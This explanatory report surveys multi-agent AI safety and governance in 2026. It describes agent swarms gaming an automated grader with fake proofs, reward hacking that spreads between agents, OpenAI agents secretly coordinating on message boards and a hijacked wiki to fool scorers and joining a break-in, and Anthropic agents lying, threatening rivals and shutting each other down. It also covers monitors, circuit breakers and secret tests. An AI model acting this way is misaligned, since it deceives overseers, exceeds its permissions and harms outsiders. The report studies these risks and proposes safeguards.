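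In one of the 34 fakes, the swarm "solved" the Jacobian conjecture, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The conjecture says, roughly, that a simple condition guarantees that one polynomial formula can be undone by another. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. The swarm's fake passed only because it didn't prove the original statement, so the grader gave credit for a conjecture that is false in its usual form, which covers all dimensions.

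### How much one simulation can show

The experiment was a case study with one model, one set of rules and one flaw. It shows that copies of the same model, under the same ban on cheating, can split into cheats and objectors without anyone telling them to, but it can't show how often this would happen. A second run might have produced no cheating if prover-theta had missed the flaw, or far more whistleblowing if the trick had spread slowly enough for the other 62 agents to notice it.

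The roles may also reflect circumstances more than any lasting difference between the agents, which had different specialities, worked on different problems and saw the fake proofs at different times. An agent that lost three problems to cheats had more reason to convert than one that lost none. Prover-phi guessed that the conference might be a test of alignment, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

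Controlled experiments can resolve some of these doubts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, which used six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, so differences in behaviour can be attributed to what they saw.

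When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most worryingly, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat and found that most agents copied it even when the label said it had been rejected. When the rejection came from an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record before. A developer who rejects a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore still help it spread.

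Vaid's agents cheated much more readily than DeepMind's, probably in part because Vaid told some of them that passing the tests was enough, while DeepMind had explicitly banned cheating. Anderson cites more reassuring work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. How easily bad behaviour spreads seems to depend a lot on the type of behaviour and on what agents believe they are rewarded for.

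### OpenAI's agents and their message boards

In both sets of experiments, researchers had given the agents a way to share their work. In two incidents in 2026, agents at OpenAI created their own way to do this. Both incidents happened during OpenAI's internal work but affected other people's websites.

The larger one led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

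The board began with one agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task honestly. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, puts the total for 7 to 13 July at about 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. The agents' most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

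The other incident happened first but became public later. OpenAI had given agents a task that involved looking things up on the web, where they were meant only to read. The agents turned DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, into a place to trade answers and tips for getting round their restrictions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers Clark quotes count 18,000 posts.

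| | German wiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When | May to June 2026 | July 2026 |
| The agents' task | Finding information on the web | A test of hacking skills |
| Where they communicated | A public wiki | A file-sharing service inside OpenAI |
| Scale | 15,000 to 18,000 posts | About 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages |
| Harm to outsiders | Misuse of the site | A break-in, which about 700 agents joined |
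| When OpenAI confirmed it | September, after a press report | July |

These numbers need some care because the investigators looked almost entirely at one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI says agents had been using its internal service to communicate since May. Anderson adds that OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

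### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI handled the two incidents differently. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, presented it at a security conference in August and gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited chains of thought. The investigators took no payment. In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of agents' reasoning, more alignment training and a central process for handling incidents. It also said the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Even if that is true, it offers little reassurance about models that a company tests with the safeguards off.

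OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until Reuters reported on it. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It called the incident a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a framework for reporting them.

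Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose either incident.

### Where were the whistleblowers?

In DeepMind's swarm, more agents objected than cheated. As of Anderson's article in late August, there was no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the others. The models and instructions were different, so the contrast could just mean that some models object more than others.

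Anderson suggests another explanation, that the hidden board mostly attracted agents inclined to join in, because an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind's library, by contrast, showed the fake proofs to every agent. If Anderson is right, a swarm that forms in secret will contain few whistleblowers, however honest the average agent is, so developers can't rely on them for a warning.

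OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subagents, which take orders from an orchestrating agent. Other laboratories also want agents that can work this way, and the problem has appeared outside OpenAI. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across tests that should have been separate.

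Training agents to resist one another can create new problems. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed this training and some business-specific training from a later model. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a codebase but had orders to convert it into different programming languages. They often tried to shut each other down instead of asking which order was correct, and some used self-replicating malware.

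## What rules and oversight could govern a community of AI agents?

If training agents one at a time doesn't make a group safe, another option is to change the conditions under which they interact. Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly looked to economics for ways to do this. Strangers can trade because contracts, reputations, courts and regulators discourage cheating, and the researchers ask which of these could work for agents. The three main papers are design proposals, not experiments, and Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero worked on all of them.

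### Markets that nobody planned

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Someone may design such a market, or it may grow as people adopt agents. The markets also differ in permeability, which is how far they and the human economy can affect each other.

| | Sealed | Permeable |
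|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market with play money and no link to real banks or shops | A supervised market where agents buy real goods through monitored channels |
| **Accidental** | Agents that trade only among themselves because dealing with people proves impractical | Shopping, booking and trading agents that simply join the human economy |

Tomašev and colleagues warn that current trends lead to the bottom right cell. They accept that a market there would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy, but they still call it a sandbox so that they can compare this default with the alternatives.

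The default is hard to avoid because no single company controls how permeable the whole market is. A bank could refuse to deal with agents, but its customers might then switch to one that accepts agents. A barrier would work only if many companies and governments agreed on it.

The main danger of a permeable market is that a crisis inside it can spread outside. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Who governs the swarm?*. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI personal assistants to negotiate at similar speeds, too fast for people to intervene.

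Sealing the market off completely would prevent this but also make the market useless, because its value comes from affecting the world outside. The researchers therefore suggest partial barriers. For example, agents could trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. This would slow the spread of a crash, though anyone who had bought the currency with real money could still lose that money.

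A designed market could also reward agents for working towards a public goal, such as reducing pollution. The researchers call this a "mission economy". They acknowledge objections to earlier missions of this kind, including that governments tend to pick winners and that progress on one goal can set back another.

### An auction with equal budgets

Markets favour people with more money, and agents could make this worse because richer people can afford better ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a remedy based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result would pass Dworkin's "envy test" for fairness if no user preferred another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

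Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a powerful computer that only one of them can use tonight. Each has 100 credits and can save unspent credits for later auctions. Ana has a deadline tomorrow, so the night is worth 70 credits to her. It is worth 50 to Ben and 20 to Chloe. If their agents are equally good, the auction goes like this:

1. The price rises from zero, and Chloe's agent drops out at 20.
2. Ben's agent drops out at 50, so Ana wins and pays 50 credits.
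3. Ana now has the computer, worth 70 to her, and 50 credits, for a total of 120. Ben and Chloe still have 100 credits each.
4. To Ben, Ana's position would be worth 50 + 50 = 100, which is no better than his own. To Chloe, it would be worth 20 + 50 = 70. Neither would swap, so the result passes the envy test.

Suppose Ben's agent can get twice as much done in a night. The computer is then worth 100 to Ben, so his agent outbids Ana's and pays 70. Or suppose the agents work equally fast, but Ana's agent underestimates how much she needs the computer and stops bidding at 40.

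| Case | Winner and price | Ana's position | Ben's position | Ben's position as Ana would value it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Ana, 50 | 70 + 50 = 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben's agent works twice as fast | Ben, 70 | 100 | 100 + 30 = 130 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| Ana's agent bids too little | Ben, 40 | 100 | 50 + 60 = 110 | 70 + 60 = 130 |

In the second case, Ana loses the computer although her need for it hasn't changed. The result still passes the test because Ben's purchase and leftover credits are worth no more to her than what she has. She might well envy his agent, but the test doesn't take agents into account. The third result fails the test, but Ana would find this out only if she knew her agent had bid badly.

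Tomašev and colleagues list both problems as limits of their proposal, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests that users wouldn't notice the second. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold items on behalf of 69 employees for a week. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger one earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet Baronchelli reports that people with the weaker agent rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did.

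Giving everyone an equally capable agent might fix this, though equal budgets can't. A public marketplace could give everyone the same model, or rerun a sample of deals with a stronger one and tell users what they had missed. Either would take computing power, and people who had paid for a better agent would presumably object to being given the same model as everyone else.

The auction also works only if each person gets one budget. If Ben registered four fake people, he would have 500 credits. This is called a Sybil attack, and the usual defence is requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. One existing system relies on confirmation from people it has already verified, and another scans the user's iris. People with no agent would still have no say in the auction, and budgets would soon become unequal if anyone could buy credits for cash.

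### Proving who an agent is and what it may do

An agent needs to identify who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent before dealing with it. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a decentralised identifier, which its owner controls without relying on a central authority. The identifier points to a file of cryptographic keys that others can use to check the agent's signature. A disposable agent could have an identifier made directly from a key, while a large company might anchor a permanent one to the Bitcoin blockchain.

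The agent would also carry verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that a selling agent had completed 200 sales. The agent would keep the certificate, and a buyer could check its signature without contacting the marketplace. The buyer would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026) proposes using the same kind of certificate to show what an agent has permission to do. In its example, one record names Alice as the owner of AgentX, which makes her accountable for it. In a separate credential, Alice authorises the agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

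A seller who checked this credential would refuse a $60,000 order. But AgentX could still spend $30,000 with each of two sellers, because neither would know about the other's sale. Preventing that takes a shared record of spending, which reveals more about Alice.

The October proposal builds on a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, that covers many kinds of signed claims, including claims about agents. Agents also have common protocols for communicating, such as Google's Agent2Agent, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that large markets will need reliable authentication and billing too. The technical parts of an identity system exist, but researchers are still working out how to combine them for agents.

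A valid credential can prove that Alice authorised AgentX, but whether she is liable for its mistakes is a legal question. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that traditional legal frameworks struggle to divide responsibility between an agent's creator, the company that deploys it and its user. They also raised the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, which would make a registered identity a requirement for trading.

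Three months later, a partly different group from Google DeepMind took a more centralised view in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Tomašev and colleagues proposed a central directory that links every agent, including those that other agents create, to the verified legal identity of its owner. This makes it easier to expel a dangerous agent, but whoever runs the directory can also shut out a competitor.

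### Reputation and privacy

Once agents have lasting identities, they can build reputations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, the public record of its past work, from trust, which is each client's own judgment of the agent. A client might trust an agent with a good record to book meetings but not to trade shares. Agents with better reputations would get more freedom and less supervision.

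A single score would be easy to manipulate. An agent could raise its score by taking a thousand easy jobs, or a competitor could lower it by hiring the agent and falsely reporting that it had failed. The researchers therefore prefer credentials for specific skills, from several issuers. They would grade an agent on how it worked, such as how clearly it explained its reasoning, as well as on whether it succeeded.

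This record-keeping threatens privacy. A permanent log of everything a personal assistant buys would reveal a lot about its owner's health, finances and habits. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, so the seller couldn't raise the price to match.

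Such proofs can also stop observers from linking one transaction to the next, but investigators need those links to detect collusion. They might recognise it from circular payments or from supposedly independent agents that keep matching each other's prices. A market could hide the links from other traders and show them only to authorised investigators, but users would then have to trust the investigators with all of that information.

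### Four layers of safeguards

No single safeguard is likely to be enough, so *Distributional AGI Safety* combines many in four layers. The table lists each layer's main measures and the problems it seems best suited to catch.

| Layer | Main measures | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Monitored links to the outside, fees for harmful actions, deposits, automatic pauses | Crashes, spam and cheating for profit | Harm that the designers didn't think to measure |
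| Safety of each agent | Alignment training, off switches, certified resistance to attack | Misaligned or easily hijacked agents, ideally before they enter | Harm from a group of individually safe agents |
| Monitoring | Automated tracking, trained human overseers, tools for tracing causes | New forms of collusion, or a group that suddenly becomes more capable | Events too fast or too well hidden for the overseers |
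| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Harm that the market's operator ignores or causes | Agents in countries with weaker rules |

The market layer would make agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, if one agent fills a shared database with summaries of what is already there, the other agents' searches get slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verified information. They add that duplicates are sometimes useful, so the fee would have to vary with the situation.

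Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, would deal with sudden instability. In 2011, for example, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook on Amazon cost more than $23 million, a case Baronchelli also recounts. A circuit breaker could first slow the agents involved or raise their transaction costs, and stop the whole market only if that failed.

An off switch in the second layer has to stop more than the agent itself. If an agent has passed parts of its task to three others, stopping it achieves little while they carry on. To stop that work too, overseers would need a record of everything the agent had started or delegated.

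Capable agents will learn to stay just inside any monitoring limit they know about. If the market pauses at 1,000 trades a minute, they can make 999. The researchers would therefore keep some limits secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do.

In the regulatory layer, insurers could charge more to cover risky agents or refuse to cover them, which would keep those agents out of markets that require insurance. Such rules matter because safety checks take time and money, so the most careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The researchers hope that clients will pay more for certified agents, but admit that risks are hard to estimate in advance.

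The layers protect one another only if they fail for different reasons, which may not be the case if AI does much of the checking. If an agent, the AI judge of its work and the automated overseer all run on the same model, one cleverly written message could fool all three.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch the agents' interactions from outside instead of trying to interpret an AGI's opaque internal workings. This is plausible if the agents trade through monitored channels, but less so if they set up their own, as OpenAI's agents did on an abandoned wiki.

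### Who answers when a task passes through several agents?

Suppose a company's agent, A, hires agent B to translate a contract, and B hires agent C to translate the section on penalties. C makes a mistake that costs the company $10,000. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, liability would follow the contracts:

1. A has no agreement with C, so A claims the $10,000 from B.
2. B answers for the whole translation and can't excuse itself by blaming C.
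3. B then claims against C under their own agreement. If that agreement limits C's liability to $2,000, B bears the other $8,000.

Agents don't own anything in the ordinary sense, so in practice the claims would fall on the people or companies behind them. This is one reason the proposals tie each agent to a legal owner.

The scheme gives B a strong incentive to choose C carefully and check its work. B would sign a report on C's performance and send it to A. A could then check B's own work and whether B had checked C's properly, without inspecting C. A would still need some reason to trust B's checking, such as certification by an outside body.

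Permissions would narrow at each step. A might let B read the whole contract, while B would show C only the section on penalties. If an attacker took over C, the damage would be limited to that section.

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about long chains, in which nobody at the top can realistically follow what happens at the bottom. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. To make sure someone can pay, agents could place a deposit with a third party before starting work. The client could dispute the result within a fixed period by putting up a matching deposit, and a panel of people or AI agents would decide any dispute that software couldn't settle.

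Human approval is useful only if the person can make a real decision. An employee who reviews hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them all, and may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The researchers would therefore let routine, low-risk tasks go through automatically and require a written justification for unusual ones.

Deposits, certificates and panels all cost money. If they make careful delegation expensive, poorer users may have to rely on unchecked agents. The researchers therefore want a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks for tasks such as payments and handling health data.

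*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), a response to the delegation paper, adds a formal method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. This could help if A gave bad instructions and C also made a mistake, because the basic scheme passes the loss from contract to contract regardless of how much each agent contributed.

Neither method helps when no contract connects the victim to the agents that caused the harm. If pricing agents from several shops learn to keep prices high, a customer who overpaid has an agreement with one shop but not with the group. For such cases, *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a company. This is difficult because a loose group of agents, unlike a company, may have no registered directors or assets, and may have broken up before anyone complains.

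### Which tool would have stopped the cheating swarm?

In Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, honest agents noticed fake proofs but couldn't remove them. This makes the conference a good test for these proposals. Several would have made little difference there, and some might have helped the agents that cheated.

| Tool | Likely effect | Cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment for accepted work | Pays the cheats | Low | Rewards any flaw in the grader |
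| Reputation scores | Raise the cheats' scores until someone corrects the record | Low | Honest agents defer to successful cheats |
| Lasting identities | Show afterwards who cheated | Some loss of privacy | Fear of retaliation could deter whistleblowers |
| Circuit breaker | Stops the spread if its trigger is right | Honest work stops too | Agents provoke pauses to hold up competitors |
| Deposits and a right to challenge results | Lets honest agents overturn fake proofs | Delay and independent checking | False challenges, or a biased judge |

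Reputation and automatic payment would have failed for the same reason as the original rules. Both depend on the grader, which was accepting the fakes.

A circuit breaker might have worked, but a simple one could easily have missed the fake proofs. They came in only about twice as fast as the genuine ones had, so a breaker set to trip at three times the normal rate would not have tripped. A better trigger would have accounted for difficulty, because progress should have slowed once only the hard problems were left.

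The right to challenge results seems the best fit, since the honest agents already had the evidence and lacked only a way to act on it. An accepted proof could stay provisional for an hour, while the problem remained open to other agents. During that hour, any agent could put down a deposit and demand a check by a second, stricter grader. If the proof was fake, the challenger would receive the cheat's deposit.

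A provisional period would also have removed much of the pressure to cheat in the conference, because a fake proof would no longer have closed a problem at once. Bariach and Law illustrate the same pressure with a hundred fishing boats that are warned about whales, and ask how many will turn back next time if ninety turn back now while ten carry on and return with a full catch.

The procedure slows down honest work, and an agent with few credits might not have enough to make a challenge. It also needs a second grader that doesn't share the first one's flaw. A vote among the agents would be a poor substitute, especially under schemes that reward agents for agreeing with the majority. Each agent would then do best by predicting the others' answers, which copies of one model would be very good at.

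### Who could enforce the rules?

The company that runs a marketplace can act fastest, because it can see the transactions, pause trading and suspend an agent within seconds. Baronchelli expects that a few such platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose an agent on one platform sells to an agent on another, and the platforms' records disagree about the price. Each platform can discipline its own agent, but neither has the authority to decide which record is right.

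Baronchelli also raises a problem of consent. When people authorise an agent to bargain for them, they accept the deals it makes within that authority. But nobody sets or authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of such deals. One example is tacit collusion between pricing agents. In experiments he cites, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high their prices went. Customers could therefore face high prices that the shop never asked its agent to charge.

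Owners are the obvious people to pay for damage their agents cause, and they can change the agents' instructions. Neely suggests making one named executive accountable for a company's whole system of agents. This would help with failures inside that company, but less with those that arise from interactions between different companies' agents, where every owner may have behaved reasonably.

States can compel platforms and owners, and only states can provide courts with authority over all the parties. But states act slowly, and agents can move to countries with weaker rules. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. These trials would produce evidence that the proposals lack, although a campus grid wouldn't attract the determined cheats that a real market would.

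Agents could do much of the routine monitoring themselves, because people can't keep up with thousands of transactions a second. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that AI overseers enforce simple rules and that a second level of automated systems place temporary holds, leaving only the hardest cases to people. Full self-government looks much further off. Anthropic finds that agents work together well when one treats another as a tool, but still struggle to deal with each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

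Any of these bodies could also abuse its position. Tomašev and colleagues want extra checks on owners or groups of agents that accumulate too much computing power, partly because a powerful group could resist attempts to correct it. They recognise that the enforcement system could fall under the control of powerful people, or even the agents it is supposed to govern. Someone who controlled the agent directory and the circuit breakers could stop a competitor's business at will.

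Baronchelli proposes dividing these powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. A platform might pause trading while an independent body investigates and a court decides on compensation. This would be slower in an emergency than a single authority, but it seems safer because capturing one institution would not give anyone control of the rest. It would also come closer to meeting his test, which is whether a person harmed by many agents at once can reach someone with the power to remedy the harm.

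Bariach and Law raise a harder problem for all of these schemes. They argue that any digital environment will include some agents that have gone rogue and some whose makers never tried to align them, and that these may outcompete well-behaved agents. They therefore want as much invested in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. The Google DeepMind proposals are an attempt to design such conditions, but their rules bind only the agents that enter the market.

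An agent that stays outside the governed market avoids its fees, deposits and checks, so the market needs a way to make staying outside less attractive. The most practical place to do this is probably where agents connect to the human economy. If banks and payment companies accepted only agents with a registered owner, an unregistered agent could still trade with others like it but would find it much harder to turn the profits into ordinary money. Banks would have to adopt the rule together, and the same difficulty in coordinating makes an accidental, permeable market the default.

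## Who should test frontier models, and when should development slow down?

Rules for agents are easier to enforce if someone has checked the models the agents run on. The companies that build frontier models still do most of that checking themselves. Hassabis wants an outside body that would check the models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the danger grows.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He published the piece in July 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, and the institute republished it two months later. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street. The financial industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

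### How the standards body would work

The process would go roughly like this:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "frontier lab". All other models are exempt.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It may also look for deception and for attempts by agents to get round their safeguards.
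4. At first, the body develops its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it writes its own and doesn't show them to the labs. It updates the tests regularly, perhaps every three months to begin with, and drops any that have become too easy.
5. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", frontier models have to pass it before anyone can deploy them in the US market.
6. If the situation is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

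The tests could also check that a model produces readable reasoning, though Hassabis doesn't propose a limit on opaque serial depth.

Hassabis told Axios in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. The US government made two further arrangements with AI companies, in August and September, but neither created such a body.

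Hassabis doesn't specify what would count as passing the tests, who would decide that they had proved effective, or what would trigger a slowdown. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could comply by submitting its model a week before launch.

A developer that expected to fail the tests might try to keep its benchmark scores just below the frontier threshold. Hassabis thinks labs will want the frontier label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". The prestige might attract a start-up looking for investors, but it gives a developer with something to hide little reason to come forward.

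### Why some tests should stay secret

Hassabis wants undisclosed tests to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns a test's particular questions rather than the general behaviour the test is meant to measure.

Suppose the body publishes 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task faster by bypassing a safeguard. A model passes if it does this in no more than 2% of them. A new model does it in 50 scenarios (10%), so its developer trains it on the published set until it does so in only five (1%), which would be a pass if this were the only test. The body then tries 500 scenarios that the developer has never seen, and the model bypasses the safeguard in 40 of them (8%). Training has removed 90% of the failures on the published scenarios but only 20% of the failures on unseen ones.

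The developer in this example may have acted in good faith. Fixing the failures that a test reveals is a normal way to improve a product, and the developer may believe that the problem is gone.

Tests of dangerous knowledge have the same weakness. A developer could train a model to refuse the 200 questions in a published biology test, but a criminal who reworded them might still get answers.

Secret tests don't stay secret for long if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can record every question. The body would have to write new questions for each model or run the model on its own secure machines. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside scientists to judge how good a test is, although the body could publish tests when it retires them. Even new questions don't help much if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

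### What governments already do

American officials had begun to arrange tests before Hassabis published his plan. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

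The 30-day period in Hassabis's essay was therefore already American policy. A May draft of the order allowed 90 days, Tech Policy Press reports, and both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. PPC Land notes that the order closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

Within two weeks, the government blocked a model anyway, banning foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to Axios, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

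To avoid the same fate, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the government. RANE (2026) reports that the company objected to making such vetting the long-term norm. Hassabis called the Anthropic case "a bit of a wake-up call".

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June order in practice set up involuntary approval, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the administration couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without an existing legal power or a new act of Congress. Both arguments seem right. The government had no general licensing power, but it could use export controls against one company, and that was enough to make others cooperate. The mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan would probably need legislation for the same reason.

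Leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary framework at the White House in August, but the administration has kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

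In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including independent board-level oversight and outside evaluators, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely.

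The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers do most of the testing themselves and don't need approval before release, but the European Commission can demand access to a model and require its withdrawal.

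| Arrangement | Who tests | Power to stop a release | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | None at first, then a compulsory test | Yes, apart from the secret tests |
| US framework of August 2026 | Officials from several parts of government | None officially | No |
| US export-control order of June 2026 | No set procedure | Yes, even after release | No procedure existed |
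| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | None in advance, but the Commission can require withdrawal | Yes |

Hassabis's plan would be more predictable than what happened to Anthropic, since a company would know in advance who would test its model and when. But a test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal test. Google DeepMind's own thresholds require approval for some risky internal uses, but the standards body would have no role in approving them unless Congress or the labs gave it one.

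### Slowing down on purpose

A 30-day review hardly slows development, because a company can train its next model while the body tests the last one. Deliberately slowing down is a separate step, which Hassabis mentions in only part of a sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, devoted an essay to it in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which makes him worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm no more misaligned than the one behind that attack, but much more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

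Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and try to prevent it. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, though he isn't asking companies to stop training models.

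He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors work this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
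- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there. It also outlines legislation that would add mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

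Legg was friendly but noncommittal about Amodei's idea. According to Constantin, he told the Financial Times that it was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Constantin describes the idea as a call to slow the release of frontier models. Amodei's essay goes further than that, because a company that delayed a release could still use the model internally to build a better one.

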